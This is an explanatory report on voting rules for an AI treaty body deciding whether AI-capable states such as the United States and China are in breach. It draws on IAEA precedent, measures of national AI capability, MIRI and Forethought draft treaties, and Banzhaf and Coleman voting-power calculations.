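# Weighted Votes and Concurrent Majorities for Finding AI-Capable States in Breach of a Treaty

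## What would be decided, and which states count as AI-capable?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would place duties on its member states, such as keeping the training of AI models below an agreed size or letting inspectors into data centres. It would also need a rule for deciding whether a member has broken them. Many treaties leave that decision to a vote of the members, and the outcome then depends a good deal on how the votes are counted.

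Some international organisations give every state the same vote, while others give more say to members with more money, people or a larger stake in the matter. In an AI agreement, unequal votes would favour the few states able to build the most advanced systems. These states are also the most likely to be accused of a breach, since a state without large data centres could hardly break a limit on large training runs. One objection is that unequal voting protects powerful states from judgement. The usual reply is that they would otherwise stay out, or join and not comply.

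### Findings, reports and sanctions

A finding is a formal decision by a treaty body that a party has breached its obligations. The accused state is the party whose compliance is in question. Depending on the treaty, a conference of all the parties, a smaller council of member states, or judges or experts may make findings. Voting weights matter only where states make the finding.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, is a useful model because its steps are easy to tell apart. Its inspectors belong to a permanent staff under a Director General, and its Board of Governors consists of 35 member states. On 31 May 2025 the agency sent its members a damning report on Iran, according to a Reuters story in the Kyabram Free Press. Days before the Board voted, the Director General warned that inspectors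 could not determine whether Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, as UN Geneva (2025) reported.

The finding came only on 12 June, when the Board resolved that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 over undeclared nuclear material amounted to "non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement", as quoted by Deccan Herald (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany had submitted the text. Nineteen states voted for it, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Russia and China could not block it because each Board member has one vote. In the preamble of the resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board commended the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of the Director General and the inspectors, but the Board itself reached the conclusion about Iran.

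The finding itself did not punish Iran either, though it could lead to an effort to restore UN sanctions later, as Michigan Public explained in *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council for the breach took a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, which the Board adopted only in September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. This time China, Russia and Niger opposed it, eight states abstained, and one did not vote because it was in arrears, diplomats told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A referral does not impose sanctions. The Security Council decides on those under its own voting rule, which gives five permanent members a veto.

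States still care about findings. Iran's government dismissed the 2025 decision as a "political resolution" and responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Whether or not the complaint was fair in this case, it has some basis in the design of the process, because inspectors report what they saw but governments with allies and rivals vote on whether that amounts to a breach.

Under an AI treaty, inspectors might establish in their report that a data centre holds 200,000 chips its government never declared. The finding would be the members' decision that this breaches the duty to declare. Cutting off the state's chip imports, if the treaty allowed it, would be a sanction and would need a further decision.

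### No AI body can do this yet

As of early December 2026, no treaty body has the power to make such a finding about AI. The newest candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its formal structure would suit the task. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that implements them. But checking on members is not one of its three priorities, which are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's work on AI. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November,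 as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization is not yet fully operational, and the United States is not on SESEC's list of 37 members.

Washington and Beijing have dealt with each other directly on AI. At a September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. On 19 November in Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions,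 though neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. No third party judges whether either government keeps these agreements.

Wider talks have gone slowly. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN-backed negotiations in Geneva on AI-powered weapons ended with no firm rules and an agreement to talk for two more years, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN has a new scientific panel of 40 experts that will publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. This is closer to the inspectors' part of the job, but the panel synthesizes existing research and does not carry out inspections. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate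 from the EU, completed a treaty on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on advanced systems. A more basic problem is that governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the safeguards, or who should set them, as the Center on International Cooperation pointed out in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### Four ways to count votes

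A future body could borrow its voting rule from an existing one. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) covers the main types, four of which are relevant here. It is a self-described rough research note and draws partly on conversations with language models.

- One state one vote: every member's vote counts the same. The UN General Assembly works this way, and so does the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, whose voting article the European Union reproduced in *Art. 25 Right to vote*.
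- Weighted vote: members cast different numbers of votes according to some measure. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the measure is mainly the size of a member's economy.
- Double majority: the body counts its whole membership twice, by two measures, and both counts must pass. Most decisions in the Council of the EU need 55% of the member states, and those states must also hold 65% of the EU's population.
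- Concurrent majority: a named class of members must also give its own separate majority. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, votes as a whole but also looks at the votes within separate groups of states, such as the large consumers of seabed minerals.

Double and concurrent majorities are easy to confuse. Every state takes part in both counts under a double majority, though a small state adds little to the count by population, whereas a concurrent majority limits the second count to states in the named class. Any of the four rules can require more than a bare majority.

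About 20% of international organisations weighted their votes in the period after the Second World War, while about 45% used majority voting and 35% required unanimity, according to figures Forethought collected, which cover 266 organisations.

Voting rules that favour powerful states differ in how precisely they require AI capability to be measured. A weighted vote requires a number for every member, and so does a double majority that uses computing power as its second measure. A concurrent majority requires only a list of capable states, meaning those that meet the treaty's test of advanced AI capability, so a measure that is too crude for the other two rules can be good enough for this one.

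### Installed computing power

Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so a country's stock of chips is a natural test of whether it is AI-capable. The research group Epoch AI estimates where these chips are from customs records and domestic production figures. Its October 2026 estimate, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. An older dataset of large AI supercomputers, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave similar shares of 75% and 15%, but it counted individual machines, while the newer estimate tracks shipments.

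If votes were allocated in proportion to installed computing power, the United States alone would hold more than half of them.

The Chinese figure is much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's supercomputer data, cautioned that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Smuggling is one reason to doubt the totals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit of AI computing power) into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Together,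 these figures very roughly imply that China's share is between 9% and 17%. China makes any list of capable states at either end of that range, but under a weighted vote it could have nearly twice as many votes at the high end as at the low end.

Drafters would also have to decide which state a chip's computing power counts toward. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, including chips in data centres abroad. Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI's ownership data do not show who uses them. Its smuggling estimates also leave out data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers. If a Chinese company trained a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, the computing power would count toward Malaysia's, the United States' or China's capability,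 depending on whether the treaty went by location, ownership or use.

### Frontier models

A treaty could instead define AI-capable states as those that produce the most advanced models. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

China looks far stronger when measured by models than by computing power. It has three-fifths as many models as the United States but only about a seventh of the computing power. The two were even closer in quality, with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7% as of March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. If they had to accept weighted votes, Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for weights based on models, and American negotiators for weights based on chips.

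However, "notable" is a loose word to base a vote on. The count comes from a database that Epoch AI's staff compile by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI warns that the database is not a census. A model counts for a country if the paper that introduced it has at least one author at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. A government could therefore get its country onto the list by having a researcher who works there added as an author on another country's paper.

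A threshold of training computation would be firmer. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* covers models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and assigns each to the country where its main organisation is based. But training at that level can cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is surely too low a bar for a privileged class. Counting total training computation instead of models brings back the list of two, since Poleg, who splits multinational models equally among the countries involved, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it in Epoch AI's database. Leading American companies have stopped disclosing how much computation they use, however, so any such measure depends on outsiders' estimates.

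### Chip design and production

A test based on the chip supply gives different answers for design and production. Design points to the same two states as before, the United States and China. The largest AI chip designers that Epoch AI tracks are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, and China's Huawei. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

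Counting chip production brings in other states. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's data on chip components also cover TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japan supplies much of the material. An unsigned web page, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, puts Japan's share at 55% of silicon wafers and 70% of the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use, though these figures are best treated as approximate.

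| | Share of AI computing power since 2022 | Notable models, 2025 | Role in AI chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 | Design |
| China | about 10% | 30 | Design (Huawei) |
| South Korea | part of the remaining 18% | 5 | Memory |
| Taiwan | part of the remaining 18% | not listed | Fabrication and packaging |
| Japan | part of the remaining 18% | not listed | Materials and equipment |
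| Netherlands | part of the remaining 18% | not listed | Lithography machines |

The shares of computing power come from Epoch AI and the model counts from Stanford HAI. Nobody has an equally good number for the last column, chip supply. Export values would give too much weight to the wrong places. Insurance Business's *US AI imports surge, report finds* describes a ranking of AI-related exports by the insurer Allianz Trade. China comes first with 18%, Taiwan second with 12% and Hong Kong third with 11%, and Singapore and Malaysia are also in the top ten. But Hong Kong and Singapore first import much of what they export. Customs codes are also too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary ones, as the World Trade Atlas cautions about its own figures. Chip supply therefore suits a rule that needs a list of states much better than one that needs weights.

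The number of states on the list determines whether one of them can block a concurrent majority alone. If the class contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so either could block a finding, including one against itself if the accused state keeps its vote. In a class of six, a majority is four, so neither could do so alone. States would therefore fight over the test for AI capability from the start, because it would determine who has blocking power. Any such list would also go out of date quickly.

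A practical weakness of these numbers is that nearly all of them trace back to one research group, Epoch AI. Stanford HAI, the Federal Reserve, Our World in Data and Poleg all draw on its data. Epoch AI publishes its methods and the limits of its data, but governments would be unlikely to let a private organisation's estimates decide how many votes they get. A treaty would need declarations from its members and some way of checking them.

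### Taiwan

Taiwan would head any list of chip producers, but it is the only one that could not simply take a seat, because treaties of this kind are normally open to states. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as a province, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it has had no place in the UN since 1971. Even in trade statistics, the World Trade Atlas lists it under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified").

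If the treaty left Taiwan out, the class of chip producers would lack the most important one. If it counted Taiwan's factories as Chinese, Beijing would get credit for capacity it does not control, which neither Taipei nor Washington is likely to accept. Inspection is probably the easier part, since the IAEA has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for decades, although Taiwan is not a member. Membership has a precedent too, since Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a status that does not require statehood. China, which had joined a few weeks earlier, tolerated this. But the WTO seldom votes, whereas in a class of six capable members Taiwan's vote could decide whether a finding against China passes. It is hard to see Beijing signing a treaty on those terms.

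## Why would a treaty give capable states a larger say?

Drafters would give capable states a larger say mainly to get the United States and China to join, pay and accept the results of votes. Giving every member of an AI treaty one vote would be simpler. The treaty would then need no list of capable states and no measure of their computing power, so Taiwan's status would matter much less.

### Joining, paying and enforcing

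A leading AI state gives up more than other members when it accepts limits, and it has better prospects outside the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A treaty would therefore gain little time unless both countries joined, which gives each of them strong bargaining power over the voting rule.

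States have previously made joining an organization depend on its voting rules. Forethought attributes the US absence from the Seabed Authority to the Authority's lack of weighted votes. When bauxite-producing countries formed an association in the 1970s, Australia was the only developed country among the founders and did not want the others to outvote it. The founders agreed to decide by unanimity so that Australia would join (Blake and Payton 2015, *Balancing design objectives*). But unanimity gave every member the same veto, so even a state that can set conditions for joining does not always ask for unequal votes.

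Another reason is that rich countries pay most of the budget in many organisations, while poorer majorities decide how to spend it. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans write in *Insuring the weak*, a working paper on the design of international organisations, that large donors have a record of demanding vetoes or leaving. Strong states also supply intelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that satellite images and documents from member states helped the IAEA to investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. Inspectors looking for a secret data centre would need similar help. However, none of those states has more than one vote on the IAEA's Board, so states do not seem to need extra votes to share intelligence.

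The enforcement argument is that a finding has little effect if the states with the power to act on it reject it. Suppose 70 small states outvoted 30 others and found that the United States had trained a model above the agreed limit. Very few small states could act on that finding. The Netherlands could, by withholding lithography machines, and Japan and South Korea also have leverage. This is a reason to give more votes to states that supply chips or the means of making them, but it is a rather weak argument for favoring states that merely own a lot of chips.

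The argument is also much stronger when the accused state is small, because American and Chinese support then makes sanctions credible. If the United States is accused, a large American vote does nothing to make a finding enforceable and may prevent one. A treaty could give capable states extra votes but suspend a state's extra votes whenever it is accused. Supporters and opponents of unequal votes disagree most about whether capable states would join on those terms, and there is little direct evidence on that question.

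### Decision costs and exploitation costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes 2014) offers a general account of why states choose the voting rules they do, based on a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes. Exploitation costs are what the outvoted states lose. A higher required majority raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. In a body of 20 equal members, a simple majority takes 11 votes and can override nine states, a three-quarters majority takes 15 and can override five, and unanimity takes all 20 and can override none.

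Posner and Sykes predict that states with similar interests will choose weaker voting rules, meaning rules closer to a simple majority. States that value the future more, which tend to be richer, should also accept weaker rules. American and Chinese interests differ sharply, so on this account an AI treaty that includes both should have a strict rule.

The calculation is different for findings of breach, however. In a trade body, a government that loses one vote can hope to win the next. Under an AI treaty, the same few states would face repeated accusations while most members faced none, so nearly all the exploitation costs would fall on capable states. Slow decisions would also be unusually harmful, since a state could finish training a prohibited model while the members were still bargaining. The theory identifies both costs, but drafters cannot use it to determine which is larger.

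Blake and Payton's dataset of the voting rules states have chosen, which supplied the shares given earlier, shows that smaller organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity. The level of democracy among the founders made no significant difference. An AI treaty would be a security agreement, so the historical pattern suggests it would be more likely to give every member a veto than to use weighted votes.

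Weighted votes are most common in development banks and in organisations that manage trade in a commodity, where contributions or trade volumes are an obvious basis for the weights. Forethought tentatively thinks that Western allies could agree on weighted votes, but concedes that states may accept them only in lending bodies or where members put in a lot of money. A treaty body that only inspects and judges would not lend, and its members would not put in much money.

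Blake and Payton also compare how voting rules affect compliance. Unanimity does best, because a state would block any decision it did not intend to follow. That advantage disappears for findings of breach, because the accused state would block them. Weighted voting brings in powerful members but does worse on compliance. That may be acceptable in an AI treaty, because the states whose compliance matters most would have most of the votes. Weighted voting would be less attractive to China if votes followed computing power, because the United States would then have a majority by itself.

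The voting rule matters even in the many organisations that avoid formal votes and look for consensus. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that governments bargain in "the shadow of the vote", knowing who would win one. She expects states in the voting minority to push for consensus whether or not they are major powers.

### Vetoes and exit clauses as insurance

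In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) examined the founding treaties of organisations created between 1945 and 2005. They found that inequality of power among the founders went together with two safeguards, veto rights and clauses that let members withdraw, and that these safeguards appeared to substitute for each other. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a summary of the research, they report exit clauses in 41% of organisations that decide by unanimity, 57% of those with equal votes and majority decisions, and 77% of those with weighted votes.

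They interpret this as insurance for weak states. Strong founders want control, weak founders fear how the strong will use it, and a safeguard makes the bargain acceptable. The data show a correlation, which cannot establish that any particular state would have stayed out without the safeguard.

The working paper sets out the logic in a small model. Let θ be the value of membership to a weak state, with staying out worth zero. Once the organisation exists, the strong states can push through a change that takes x from the weak state and gives it to them, leaving the weak state with θ − x. If the weak state cannot leave, the voting rule does not stop x from exceeding θ. If it can leave freely, it will do so once θ − x falls below zero. The strong states therefore have to keep x at or below θ to retain it, so a withdrawal clause can restrain them even if no state ever uses it.

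A "weak" state in this model is any state that expects to be outvoted, however large its army or economy. In an AI treaty with equal votes, the weak states could be the United States and China. They could ask for an easy exit instead of extra votes.

An AI treaty would not work if states could leave freely, because a state could withdraw when inspectors got close, keep its chips and resume training. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires twelve months' notice, during which the treaty's bodies may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* of it. That makes leaving harder and removes much of the protection that a right to withdraw would offer. A state that cannot leave easily has more reason to insist on votes, and this is a better argument for unequal voting than the ones about money and intelligence.

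### Intelsat

Dominant states sometimes accept limits on their own votes. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation to run communications satellites. According to Forethought, the United States could have built such a system alone but gave up some control for the good publicity of an international body. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system.

Under the interim agreement, an important decision always needed the American votes. It also needed another 12.5 percentage points, which required at least some European support. After 60 days this extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which the non-European members could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision but could not block it if the other members voted with the United States.

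The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, went further by capping any one member's vote at 40% and requiring two-thirds of the votes for substantive decisions. A member with 40% could still block a two-thirds majority, but the United States also accepted a rule that allowed it to be outvoted: all but three of the governors on the board could pass a decision regardless of their combined weight.

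Intelsat supports the view that a leading AI state might accept limits. But it ran a business, and its members voted on matters such as satellites and contracts. A government can accept losing such a vote more easily than losing one on whether it has broken a security treaty.

### MIRI's council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council's "proactive" decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates monitoring. Council members would fund the regular budget.

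Under Article XI, a party that suspected a breach would notify the other state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to provide clarification. If that failed, the concerned party could take the matter to the Council. If the Council determined that there was a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The Council would make the finding, and the technical body could only supply documents and recommendations.

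The draft does not specify whether a determination counts as a "proactive" decision, but it provides no other voting rule for the Council, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as governing by unanimous consensus. No clause makes an accused member step aside. Both of the Council's members would thus have to vote for any finding, so a finding against China would need China's own vote, while Japan would have no vote on a finding against it. China could also block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), which requires consensus. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator", but it is hard to see how it could be neutral in a dispute between its only two members.

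Article XII offers a way around the deadlock. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take Protective Actions without waiting for a finding. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, though the draft treats them as a last resort. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

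This arrangement takes the participation argument about as far as it can go. Neither the United States nor China could ever lose a vote, and each would keep its own intelligence effort and receive all of the technical body's information. The drawback is that the parties could not reach a collective judgement in the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on the strength of its own intelligence, other governments would have no finding on whether China had broken the agreement.

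An earlier version was much closer to an ordinary international organisation. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats, and the other ten members would be elected. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would take two-thirds of the votes, as would exempting certain kinds of training. Challenge inspections and all other decisions, including findings of breach, would need only a simple majority. If every member voted, eight could find the United States in breach over its objection.

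The annotations explain that this structure suits a world where many governments already recognise a common interest, and mention a narrow agreement between the United States and China as an alternative. The later draft adopts that alternative, citing "underlying geopolitical realities", but gives no evidence that either government had rejected the earlier voting rule.

### Forethought's 52%

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes Intelsat as its model. It mainly proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without permission. The decisions closest to findings of breach are those on enforcement and on whether a non-member is in "good standing", both of which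 the draft treaty in the appendix lists among the "major decisions". A non-member's standing determines whether it receives benefits or loses access to AI-related trade.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would get 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy equity too, but it would carry no votes.

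Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the main proposal, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision through its share of the votes, and any four founders could block one by refusing together. If Japan were accused, it would need three other founders on its side to defeat a finding. China could join later but would not be a founder. Even with the support of every other non-founder, it could not block a decision on which the founders were united, because non-founders would together hold at most 33% of the votes, just short of the third needed.

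These sums assume that all the equity carries votes, which it may not. The proposal does not explain whether the two-thirds is a share of all equity or only of the equity that votes. It is also unclear whether countries that hold part of the reserved 10% without being members could vote. If only voting equity counts, the American position changes a good deal:

| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
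|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 points | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except 23 points sold to companies | 67.5% | none |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 77.6% | none |

The United States passes the two-thirds mark by itself whenever the voting equity is 78 points or fewer. That would be the case at the start, before anyone had bought equity, and could happen again if companies bought nearly all the equity on sale. The requirement for six founders would still restrain the United States, but the appendix leaves it out. Under the treaty text as drafted, the United States might therefore be able to make findings against other members on its own.

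Counting all 100 points has the opposite effect. If only the founders' equity carried votes, they would hold 67 points and need 66.7 to pass a major decision, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block it. An AI treaty that lets companies or non-members hold equity would have to specify which total counts, because that determines whether one state controls findings or almost every founder can stop them.

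Forethought's plan would restrain the United States through more than votes. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six founders would have to agree to unlock it. A founder that suspected the United States of seizing control could act at once, much as a party could under MIRI's Article XII, but with far less violence.

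### The case for one state, one vote

Supporters of equal votes start from the legal principle that states are sovereign equals, whatever their size. Critics have long replied that equal votes are unfair to people in large countries. Payton quotes Carlos Romulo, the Philippine delegate to the 1945 conference that founded the UN, who complained that equal voting gave one citizen of Iceland as much power as 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Romulo concluded that the great powers needed a veto. Payton objects that by this reasoning India, Indonesia and Brazil should have received more voting rights than Britain or France.

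Votes based on AI capability would fit Romulo's argument even less well. The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power but only about 4% of its people. MIRI's premise that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone is also an argument against such votes, since it implies that people in countries without a large data centre have as much at stake as Americans do.

The case for equal votes is stronger when states are voting on a finding of breach. Members who put more money into a bank have a plausible claim to more say over how to lend it. But a finding settles whether a state did what it had promised, and owning more chips does not make a government a better judge of that. Judges on international courts have equal votes for much the same reason. Government delegates are less impartial than judges, however, and a majority of small states could be just as political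 as a minority of large ones.

Even with equal votes, the United States would have more influence than Iceland. Daßler and colleagues note that powerful states have better access to an organisation's staff and are better at organising majorities. Weaker states can also offer something in return for a fair vote, since they host data centres and lie on smuggling routes. Malaysia's customs officers, for example, may do more to enforce a limit on Chinese computing power than another American inspector would.

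The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The United States and Russia had the largest declared stockpiles, so they had more to fear from a finding of breach than almost any other state, yet both joined. Each of the 41 members of the convention's Executive Council has one vote, and the council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The convention reserves some of each region's seats for countries with large chemical industries, so the strongest states can expect a seat but get no extra votes. An AI treaty could do the same for capable states. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and no government has shown a similar wish to give up its most advanced AI.

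## How is the power to pass or block a finding measured?

A state's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often it can change a result. The standard example is Luxembourg. From 1958 to 1972, the six members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, took some decisions by weighted vote. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other yes votes totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes.

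Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, points out that Luxembourg had no power over these decisions, although it looked overrepresented, with one vote for 310,000 people against West Germany's one for about 13.6 million. Large members can have a greater share of the power than of the votes. The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the IMF but 23.26% of the power over ordinary decisions, on the measure used by Petróczy (2025) in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*.

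### Counting the divisions

The usual way to measure voting power goes back to the statistician Lionel Penrose in 1946. According to *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003), the American jurist John Banzhaf and the sociologist James Coleman later reached similar ideas without knowing of his work. All three started from the possible ways a vote could go.

If each member votes yes or no, a body of n members can divide in 2ⁿ ways. A winning coalition is a set of members whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal, and a blocking coalition is a set whose no votes are enough to defeat it. "Coalition" means only that the members voted the same way, whether or not they agreed to do so. A member is critical in a division if switching its vote alone would reverse the result.

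Suppose a treaty body has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a finding takes 51. There are eight possible divisions:

| Members voting yes | Yes votes | Result | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fails | None |
| A | 50 | Fails | B, C |
| B | 49 | Fails | A |
| C | 1 | Fails | A |
| B, C | 50 | Fails | A |
| A, B | 99 | Passes | A, B |
| A, C | 51 | Passes | A, C |
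| A, B, C | 100 | Passes | A |

The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A is one vote short of winning alone, so B's 49 votes give B no more power than C has with one. A is a blocking coalition by itself, and so are B and C together, since A cannot win without at least one of them.

The measures are all calculated from two counts. W is the number of winning coalitions, here 3. S is the number of winning coalitions in which a given member is critical, which is 3 for A and 1 each for B and C. The formulas come from Leech (2002), *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*.

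| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | S ÷ the sum of S over all members | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Power to prevent | S ÷ W | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate | S ÷ (2ⁿ − W) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Absolute Banzhaf measure | S ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A member's Banzhaf index is its share of all the cases in which one member's switch would change the result. B has 49% of the votes but 20% of the power, the same as C. Coleman's two measures distinguish the power to stop a proposal from the power to rescue one. A could defeat every proposal that would otherwise pass, so its power to prevent is 1. It could rescue three of the five that would otherwise fail, so its power to initiate is 3/5, which equals its Banzhaf index only by coincidence in this example. Both measures use the same S because every winning division in which a member is critical has a matching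 losing division that differs only in that member's vote.

Coleman also measured the power of the body as a whole to act. This is the share of all divisions in which a proposal passes, W ÷ 2ⁿ, which here is 3/8.

A state that fears an accusation would care most about its power to prevent a finding, while a state that wants the treaty enforced needs power to initiate one.

### What a higher threshold changes

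The Banzhaf index is useful for comparing members under one rule but misleading for comparing rules. In Felsenthal and Machover's example of a body with three equal members, each member has an index of 1/3 under both simple majority and unanimity, because the shares must add up to 1. On the absolute measure, however, each member's power falls from 1/2 under majority to 1/4 under unanimity. Coleman's measures make the change easier to interpret. Unanimity raises each member's power to prevent from 1/2 to 1 and cuts its power to initiate from 1/2 to 1/7.

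When votes are unequal, raising the threshold can increase one member's power while reducing another's. If the body of A, B and C required two-thirds of the votes instead of 51, a finding would need both A and B, and C's vote would never matter. B's Banzhaf index would rise from 20% to 50% and its power to prevent from 1/3 to 1. A could still block any finding, but its power to initiate would drop from 3/5 to 1/3. A state negotiating over an AI treaty could therefore gain more from a change in the threshold than from a large increase in its votes.

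Abstentions complicate these measurements because nearly all the theory assumes that members vote either yes or no. The IAEA Board's 2025 finding on Iran passed by 19 votes to 3. Under a two-thirds rule, it would still have passed if only yes and no votes counted, but it would have failed if the rule required two-thirds of all 35 members, which is 24. A treaty's drafters would have to decide how abstentions count before anyone could calculate its members' power.

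### Influence or a share of a prize

The main alternative to the Banzhaf index is the Shapley-Shubik index, which comes from game theory. One way to calculate it is to have the members join the yes side one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often each member turns a losing group into a winning one. Three members can join in six orders. A makes the group a winning one in four of them, and B and C do so in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, compared with Banzhaf shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

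The two indices give similar values here, but they measure different things. Felsenthal and Machover explain that the Shapley-Shubik index estimates how much of a fixed prize each member could expect if the winners divided it among themselves. The Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes. Coleman objected to the idea of a prize because most votes commit a whole body to an action, which the winners cannot divide among themselves. His objection applies well to findings of breach. If a treaty body finds that a state has hidden a data centre, the finding stands for every member, including those who voted against it. The Banzhaf index and Coleman's measures therefore suit findings better than the Shapley-Shubik index does.

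### Can the measure leave out politics?

All the Banzhaf-type measures count each possible division of the members into yes and no votes once. This is equivalent to assuming that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Governments don't vote this way, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether that makes the results worthless.

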